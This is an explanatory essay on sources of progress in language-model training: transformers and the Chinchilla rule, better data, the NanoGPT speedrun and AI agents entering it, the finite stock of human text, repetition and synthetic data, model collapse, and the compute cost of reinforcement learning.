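The benefit of the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. At about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a gaming card can perform in under two days, the 2020 advice and the Chinchilla rule lead to almost the same loss, so someone who compared them at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 2 × 10²³ FLOP the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold. They used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally printed, and with the corrected constants the reduction is about fivefold.

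They estimate a total gain over an LSTM of 21,400 times at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they treat as the 2025 frontier, although the largest runs that year were far bigger. The moves to transformers and to the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, they estimate a total gain of 6,930 times, or 2.2-fold a year. The 2024 study's estimate is about three times as large, and that difference remains unexplained.

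Small groups benefited from the transformer. According to the two curves, an LSTM would need well over a thousand times more compute to match a transformer trained for a year on one gaming card. But a group that already uses transformers and never buys a bigger machine gets nothing more from that invention. If a laboratory increases its compute 4.2-fold a year, its advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year even if it invents nothing new, but it makes no software progress measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of what researchers have counted as software progress therefore comes from buying more chips.

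### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments used very little compute. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range.

A revised version of the study gives a lower central estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023, 3,360 times, but this figure depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. In either case, most of the gain came from transformers and the Chinchilla rule.

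The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while few have tried to train LSTMs on large amounts of web text. Gundlach and colleagues lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by removing dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables some of a network's units during training. More tuning of this kind could narrow the gap.

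Critics have also objected that the study tested only a handful of techniques and left out many used in recent models, such as DeepSeek's compressed memory for earlier tokens. One of the researchers replied that the omitted techniques came after the period they were trying to explain. That is a fair defence of the historical result, but the study provides little evidence about progress since 2023. It also trained all its models on the same collection of text, so it could not detect any gain from better data.

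### Better training data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress in training recipes and progress in data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, whose developers published their whole method. The 2019 text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

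Patel and Han then trained models using combinations of old and new recipes and old and new text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different collections of text are hard to compare, so they tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

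Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But anyone can download these recipes and text collections, so a small group gets the whole gain for free. A gaming card could complete the largest of the runs in under two days.

A year earlier, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) had proposed almost the same experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* and predicted that the gains would come mostly from data. Millidge's main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having a nearly identical design and training method. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection that included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, similar to those used to test the models.

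Millidge compares this to a child whose parents have coached it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 might well do better on questions about obscure internet forums from 2008, but nobody tests for that. So part of the measured gain comes from training text that matches the tests more closely, and models may have improved less on tasks that nobody prepared them for. Millidge wrote from experience in the field and gave little detailed evidence, but Patel and Han's results support the argument at small scale.

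A small group cannot get all of the improved data. The big laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they keep the results private. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply human-written training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from the big laboratories. A small group can get some of the benefit through distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate. Training it took 3% of the larger model's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model itself.

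### Whether data matters as much for large models

Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not hold for frontier models. One is that a small model has little capacity, so each bad page takes up space that a good one could have used, while a large model can train on a lot of poor text and still learn from the good parts.

Strict filtering also leaves less text. A large training run would have to repeat the remaining pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. The problem is greater for frontier models because their developers use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The amount of text left therefore partly determines how long better text can keep driving progress.

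The factor of 3.7 for recipes may also understate their value to a large laboratory. Many changes to model design make large runs possible by keeping the numbers in the computation from growing out of control or by fitting the model into memory. These problems rarely occur in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so an experiment at that scale captures little of the benefit of solving them.

Some evidence from larger runs also suggests smaller gains from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of text collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The researchers who made the comparison claimed that their own collection cut the compute needed tenfold, but most of the common web collections were within a factor of three of each other.

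The results on data and on transformers are compatible. Patel and Han started in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so they could not measure the gain from that switch, which was the largest that Gundlach and colleagues found. Epoch AI thinks both data and scale matter, but that data better explains recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

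### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun tests what people can discover with small training runs. Contestants must train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They use eight H100s, and the fastest time wins. The starting point was a 2024 program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which took 45 minutes.

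| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost of the training run fell from $12 to about three cents, so a small group can easily afford to enter the contest. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, reports that 36 people had set 77 records by March 2026.

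Most of the gain up to then came from fairly ordinary engineering. METR used an AI model to help sort the records by originality, and attributed about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to shallow or moderate changes. One contestant cut the time by adopting a newly released programming library, and another by lowering one setting from 30 to 15. Techniques taken directly from published work contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Inventions became more common after January 2025, when contestants had used up most of the published ideas, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also describes.

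In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the time would cost about $170,000, far more than the chips cost for any single run.

Then Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in one step. The method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. This was a bigger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined, so small-scale research can still produce large jumps. The hints may help large models much less, because a frontier model has plenty of room to store common phrases, unlike a model with 124 million parameters.

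The speedrun also gives a rough rate of progress for models of this size. METR cites two analyses that estimate the FLOP needed for training has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since the original GPT-2, not counting the latest records. At that rate, it would take 17 to 20 years before one gaming card could train a GPT-4 in a year, compared with four years at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year. The speedrun's training text is fixed, so its rate leaves out gains from better data, which would shorten the wait.

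### A method that spread to very large models

The speedrun's most influential invention is Muon, which first appeared in the third record. Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that calculates how to change the parameters at each step. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats the proposed change to a layer's parameters as a single matrix, or grid of numbers. A few directions usually dominate that change, so the model learns little in the others. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, to give all the directions roughly equal strength.

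Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Moonshot had to add a safeguard to keep such a large run stable, but the basic method still worked. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study which found that Muon hardly changes the slope of the scaling curve, so it saves a similar share of compute at any size. Its benefit was therefore already visible on a small machine, which made it easier to discover there. Because the method was public, large laboratories could use it too, so it did not help small groups catch up.

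Small runs are a poorer guide to other ideas. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small runs but fail in large ones. By contrast, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, so a small group that had the idea in 2019 would have needed a much larger model to find out that it worked.

### AI agents as contestants

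AI systems have also started to compete in the speedrun. By April 2026, four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR judged all four useful but fairly shallow, though not obviously shallower than recent human records. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months without the human contestants noticing.

The company Prime Intellect tried this on a larger scale, using a separate version of the contest in which contestants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and aim to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took around 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, or about ten weeks on an eight-chip server.

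The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. It mainly combined and tuned methods that people had already published. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with new ideas, none improved on the baseline.

By the time of a later trial, people had cut the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on that trial, in which 18 models made 153 runs, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54%. The agents had no internet access this time, so they could not copy the latest entries. Prime Intellect found that none of them had produced a fundamentally new method. Better models were clearly better at small-scale research, but it is uncertain whether AI could keep improving its own software quickly without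 more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* connects that question to how much of the progress depends on scale.

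## The supply of human-written text

Better text has made training much cheaper, but the supply of new human-written text grows slowly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If both trends last, the big laboratories will run short of new text before they run short of chips. When that happens depends on how much usable text exists and how much each model needs.

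### Estimating the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate, which they revised in 2024. They began with the indexed web, meaning the pages a search engine can find, and put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies most open training collections. The average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

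250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, so the researchers ran a simulation that drew them from plausible ranges. It gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be useful for training. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it. They also assumed that training on the good text repeatedly would be equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. At the middle of each range, about 20% and a factor of four, the 510 trillion tokens contain about 100 trillion usable ones, and repeating those gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion.

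Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The forecast so far

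In 2024 the largest known training sets had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a projection of future compute and concluded that a single training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

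Disclosed training sets have since grown more slowly than that. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. A year later Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 and Meta reported 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, used 45 trillion. This is a threefold increase in about two and a half years, or 1.6-fold a year. A training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2031 at that pace, or in early 2029 at the forecast's pace. The leading American laboratories publish no totals, so their training sets could be much larger.

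Some researchers think the shortage has already begun. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes the high-quality public text used for frontier training as exhausted. In 2025, laboratories were also reported to have gained little from larger pretraining runs because they lacked good text. However, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) pointed out that the public evidence would look the same if more good text brought low returns.

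The disagreement is partly about what counts as good text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open collection, keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in one copy of Common Crawl, or 1.6%. If only that share of the indexed web were usable, the web would hold about 8 trillion good tokens, equivalent to about 32 trillion if each were used four times. DeepSeek has already trained on more than that.

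### How much text a larger run needs

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D also gives the amount of text a run needs. For a compute budget C and a ratio of r tokens per parameter, the number of tokens is

D = √(r × C / 6)

The table applies this to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 and to two higher ratios, one from Vladimir Nesov's argument about mixture-of-experts models and one from DeepSeek-V4.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 240 tokens per parameter | 600 tokens per parameter |
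|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 63 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 200 trillion | 320 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 180 trillion | 630 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 580 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 3,200 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the effective stock of human-written text is enough for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP but not for one of 10²⁹ FLOP. At 600 tokens per parameter, it is barely enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

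Nesov called the problem the "MoE data wall" in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few of its parameters on each token, so the same compute can process more tokens. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained many such models with fixed compute budgets to find the size that gave the lowest loss. As they made the models sparser by using a smaller share of the experts on each token, the best model had more parameters in total, used fewer of them on each token, and trained on more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern.

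Nesov estimated from these results that a model using one in 32 of its experts needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its dense Llama 3 405B, so the sparse model would need about 240. Nesov expected new data centres to allow runs of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. At 240 tokens per parameter, such a run would need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of Common Crawl before filtering.

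Nesov's ratio looks reasonable, since DeepSeek goes well beyond it, partly through deliberate overtraining. V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, and V4.1-Flash on about 2,800. The compute forecast looks too high for most models. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish disclosed, each would need at most 63 trillion tokens at Nesov's ratio. A developer short of text can also choose a lower ratio and accept a model that costs more to run.

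### Using the same text again

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that about four passes over a text collection worked nearly as well as one pass over four times as much text. Further passes helped less, but were still of some use up to about fifteen. They also found that adding computer code could increase the effective amount of training data by another factor of two.

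After too many passes over its training text, a model overfits, meaning it memorises that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. One commenter on Nesov's essay suspected that this would happen sooner with very large collections. Twenty explanations of the same equation in different words are already repetition, so a second pass might teach the model little.

Later experiments support that suspicion. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and extended the Chinchilla formula to cover reused text:

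L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of new tokens, and D′ is the number of tokens the developer gets by repeating or paraphrasing them. The factor η is the value of a reused token relative to a new one. Because η falls as D′ grows, reuse can add only a limited amount, however long training continues. That limit shrinks as the model gets larger and as the amount of text per parameter increases.

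With their fitted constants and 20 new tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only half the original text for one with 100 billion. The second figure is a rough estimate at best, because it extrapolates to a model more than 160 times larger than any they trained. If it is right, the factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues used is much too high for frontier models.

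Mixture-of-experts models tolerate repeated training data less well than dense models. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two types using equally many parameters per token. A dense model with 80 million parameters could train on the same text eight times with little harm. Repetition began to harm the mixture-of-experts models at four passes, and by 32 they had fallen behind the dense models. How quickly a model overfitted depended on its total parameters, including those not used for a given token. Jha and colleagues suggest that the choice of experts for each token settles early in training, so each expert keeps training on the same small part of the text.

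This makes Nesov's problem worse, because the models that need the most text gain the least from repeating it. Strong dropout helped a great deal, keeping the mixture-of-experts models ahead of the dense models even after more than 64 passes over the same text. But no technique made repeated text as good as new text.

### Getting more from each token

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, their best model had a loss of 3.75, and making more passes over the text or adding more parameters raised the loss.

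They then increased weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter can stay large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise accidental details. The largest models needed a weight decay of about 3.2, roughly thirty times the usual 0.1. With weight decay tuned for each model size, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

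Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the value of this change in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. In their formula, a weight decay of 1.0 removed about 70% of the harm from overfitting. They also concluded that, after a certain number of passes through the data, a developer should use any further compute for a larger model.

Kim and colleagues improved the result further by training several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the ordinary method would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. They extrapolated that infinitely many models of unlimited size would raise the factor to 5.17. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained on text written by an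 ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

A small group could do this research. If each of the five large models was trained for 16 passes, as the team's tuning rule implies, training them all took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over three weeks on one RTX 4090. Finding good settings took many more runs, but this kind of research still doesn't need a cluster.

Scaling the method up to the frontier in the same proportions would relieve the shortage of text but create a much larger shortage of compute. The models in the experiments had more parameters than training tokens, while frontier models have hundreds of tokens for every active parameter. The team's model with 300 million parameters made 16 passes over 200 million tokens. A laboratory that copied those proportions with 45 trillion tokens would need a dense model with 68 trillion parameters. Training it would take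 about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 600 times the estimate for Grok 4, and the ensemble would require more such models.

Diffusion language models seemed to offer another way to learn more from scarce text. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary model learns to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating a passage gives the model a new task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that ordinary models led at first but began to overfit after many passes, while the diffusion models kept improving.

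Much of that advantage may come from the hidden tokens alone. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) finds that ordinary models do as well or better when training also includes dropout and weight decay. Developers may therefore be able to get the benefit without switching to a new kind of model.

### Filtering hard or keeping more text

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether strict filtering, which forces a developer to repeat text more often, still helps when compute is plentiful. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each version until more training stopped helping.

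The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and at least 330 million parameters. Even adding documents with their words in random order, twice as many as the original ones, eventually improved the results of a model with 330 million parameters. A shuffled sentence about Paris still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that without getting worse at word order.

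The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text. A model with a billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on the output of one standard filter after a single pass over 670 million tokens, but with 10 billion tokens this took about ten passes. Mohri and colleagues predict that the unfiltered 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is two thousand times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and ten times what one forecast expects the largest training runs to use in 2030.

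Until then, a moderate filter is probably best. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the strictest selection, but they judged that a few passes over moderately filtered text would beat both. As laboratories get more compute, they can loosen their filters, so the stock of useful text grows. The estimate of 400 trillion tokens is instead based on a fixed usable share.

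### Text written by models

AI can also write training text. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers have had most success with rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a real document as, say, an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. The facts still come from a person, but the new model is trained on several versions of them.

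In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to their 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase every document up to 32 times. A model trained with the rephrased text matched one trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and further rephrasing seemed unlikely to help. Building longer documents worked better. Joining all the versions of a document raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations linking each part of the original to the next raised it to 1.80. Llama was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement may be distillation from a stronger model, although the researchers doubt that this explains all of it.

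Other studies report larger savings, but in compute rather than data. Qin and colleagues cite one in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that a mix with about 30% rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. These speedups can be very valuable to a developer, but they don't mean that one real token can now replace five.

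The gains from paraphrasing may also shrink as models grow. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing beat plain repetition only for small models with little text, and their formula predicts that it stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. But the paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a much larger model probably has little to learn from their wording. Paraphrases from a model that writes better might give a different result.

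Generating the text takes a fairly small share of the compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) puts it at 27% of the total for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion. If a laboratory had 45 trillion tokens, rephrasing all of them 32 times with a model of Llama's size would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimate for training GPT-4. Training on the resulting 800 trillion tokens would take far more.

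Smaller developers can download text of this kind. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model of the same name trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from the public Nemotron collections. The mixture included synthetic questions and answers.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also do damage. Suppose a model uses a word once per million tokens on average, and a simple new model learns word frequencies from a million tokens of that model's output. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears in them. If it doesn't appear, the new model will never use it, and neither will any later model that learns only from the new one. Over many rounds, rare words, facts and styles disappear, which researchers call model collapse.

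*Context Collapse* (2026) surveys the most pessimistic results, including a mathematical argument that even 0.1% synthetic text in the training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. Many earlier studies assumed that developers throw away all their old text each round and train only on the newest model's output. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that this is unrealistic, because synthetic text joins the human text already on the internet. In the mathematical models it reviews, the error grows without limit if new text replaces the old, but not if new text is added to the old. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this for well-behaved models and proves that there are exceptions.

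Experiments with a single round of training on model-written text are mostly reassuring. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports no sign of collapse from rephrased web text at any scale developers are likely to reach soon. Textbook-style articles that a model wrote from scratch did produce patterns like those in the theory. Kim and colleagues improved on a small model by training a fresh copy on a mixture of real text and the first model's writing. The danger therefore seems greatest when a developer drops the human text or asks a model to invent content without a source. Nobody has published a test of many successive rounds at frontier scale.

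### Trading compute for text

Repeating passages, training several models, keeping poor pages and generating new versions of good ones all use more compute to reduce the need for new text. Training a larger model does too, and the corrected Chinchilla formula can roughly estimate how much extra compute that takes. The table starts from a run of 10²⁸ FLOP with 180 trillion tokens and shows what it would take to reach the same loss with less text and a larger model.

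| Text available | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 180 trillion tokens | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Half as much | 1.1 times as much |
| A quarter as much | 2.6 times as much |
| An eighth as much | More than a thousand times as much |

The formula comes from far smaller runs, so the exact multiples are unreliable, especially the last. But it is plausible that a little more compute can make up for a moderate shortage of text, while a severe shortage would require more than anyone can afford. A quarter of 180 trillion is 45 trillion, the amount DeepSeek used in 2026, so a laboratory could make up for that shortage with two or three times the compute. For runs up to about 10²⁸ FLOP, a shortage of text mainly increases the compute needed. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would depend much more on repetition and synthetic text, which researchers have tested in public mostly on models with a few billion parameters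 or fewer.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) calculates that as text becomes more expensive, the cheapest plan is to use less of it and make more passes over it. A small group, by contrast, has far more text available than it can process. One gaming card can process 83 billion tokens in a year, about 2% of DCLM-Baseline, so such a group should filter as strictly as it can and use each token once.

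## Training by trial and error, and the supply of tasks

A developer that runs short of human text can still use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the model's own attempts at tasks. The developer has to supply problems that the model can solve some of the time and a reliable way to check the answers. For problems that are still too hard, the developer also needs demonstrations by someone who can solve them.

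### One step of training

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of the subject, used a fairly standard procedure. Meta's researchers and their university colleagues started with a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the program picked 48 problems and the model attempted each one 16 times, making 768 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. A checker then compared the final answers with the correct ones.

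Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The program compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = score − average score of the 16 attempts

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The method doesn't measure which of the thousands of tokens led to the right answer, so it treats all the tokens in an attempt alike and relies on many attempts to average out the mistakes.

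If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases, and one that solves it 99% of the time will succeed at all 16 in 85% of cases too. Khatri and colleagues therefore left such problems out of each step's calculation. They also permanently removed any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. Both changes improved the final results.

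Training therefore uses up tasks in a different way from text. The longest run went through the problems at least six times, and each pass produced new attempts to learn from, but once the model has mastered a problem, it stops being useful and the developer needs harder ones. For problems that the model never solves, *CoScale-RL* (2026) proposes collecting more worked solutions and training the model to imitate them. Once the model sometimes succeeds by itself, the method switches to reinforcement learning with more attempts.

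### How little one score teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from training by trial and error. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In training by trial and error, a pass-or-fail score gives it at most one bit, however long the attempt was.

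The table applies this to one of Khatri and colleagues' steps, assuming every attempt used its full token limit. Reinforcement learning takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because the model has to generate each token before training on it.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 million | 11 million |
| FLOP | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Information, at most | 33 million bits | 768 bits |

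Pretraining provides about 57,000 times as much information per FLOP as training by trial and error. The ratio rises to 4 million when each attempt is a million tokens long, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for programming tasks that take a person an hour and a half. A score provides even less information when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, because the result is easier to predict. At a success rate of 10%, it provides only 0.47 bits.

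Ord stresses that these are upper limits. Some bits are also much more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of forgettable web pages, while the score measures performance on the task the developer wants done. A score that gives partial credit can also provide more than one bit. Trial-and-error training greatly improved DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME, a mathematics competition, even though it provided few bits and used less than 4% as much chip time as pretraining. Pretraining had presumably already given the model most of the skills it needed.

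### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long run from its early part, as researchers can in pretraining. They called their training method ScaleRL and measured the share of 1,000 unseen problems that the model solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of tasks solved at the start, R is the share solved after compute C, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments B was about 2, which means that twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94% and ten times gives 99%, so further compute soon adds little.

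The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. A curve fitted to the first half of the run correctly predicted the second half. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A server with eight GB200s would need 17 months for the longest run and almost six years for the whole study. The first trials of each design choice were shorter, at about 4,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on the server. The arithmetic for a single step would take an RTX 4090 about three hours.

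However, short trials can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings. Training with smaller batches of problems gave better results early on but worse results later. Allowing longer attempts slowed the model's progress at first but raised its ceiling. Doing the final layer's arithmetic more precisely raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 52% to 61%, without adding any new problems.

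The ceiling applies to one model and one collection of problems. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model trained with the same method, surpassed the small model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better pretraining can therefore replace some of the trial and error. The researchers did not determine how the ceiling depends on the number and variety of problems, which a developer would need to know to choose between buying chips and buying tasks.

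*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate change predictably as compute grows. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds compute roughly constant and studies how to divide it between a larger model, more attempts, more learning and better scoring. Scoring is included because the checker may also be a large AI model, which takes compute to run.

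### Ord's estimate of the price

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* is more pessimistic, based on charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Letting o1 reason for 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing its reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the training compute. The o3 chart shows a roughly similar rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

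Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from one generation would take about 1,000 times as much compute when running the model, or three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as longer reasoning does, it would need six, or about a million times as much compute.

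The early gains still required little additional compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. The next table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes total training compute, counting pretraining as 1.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
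| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

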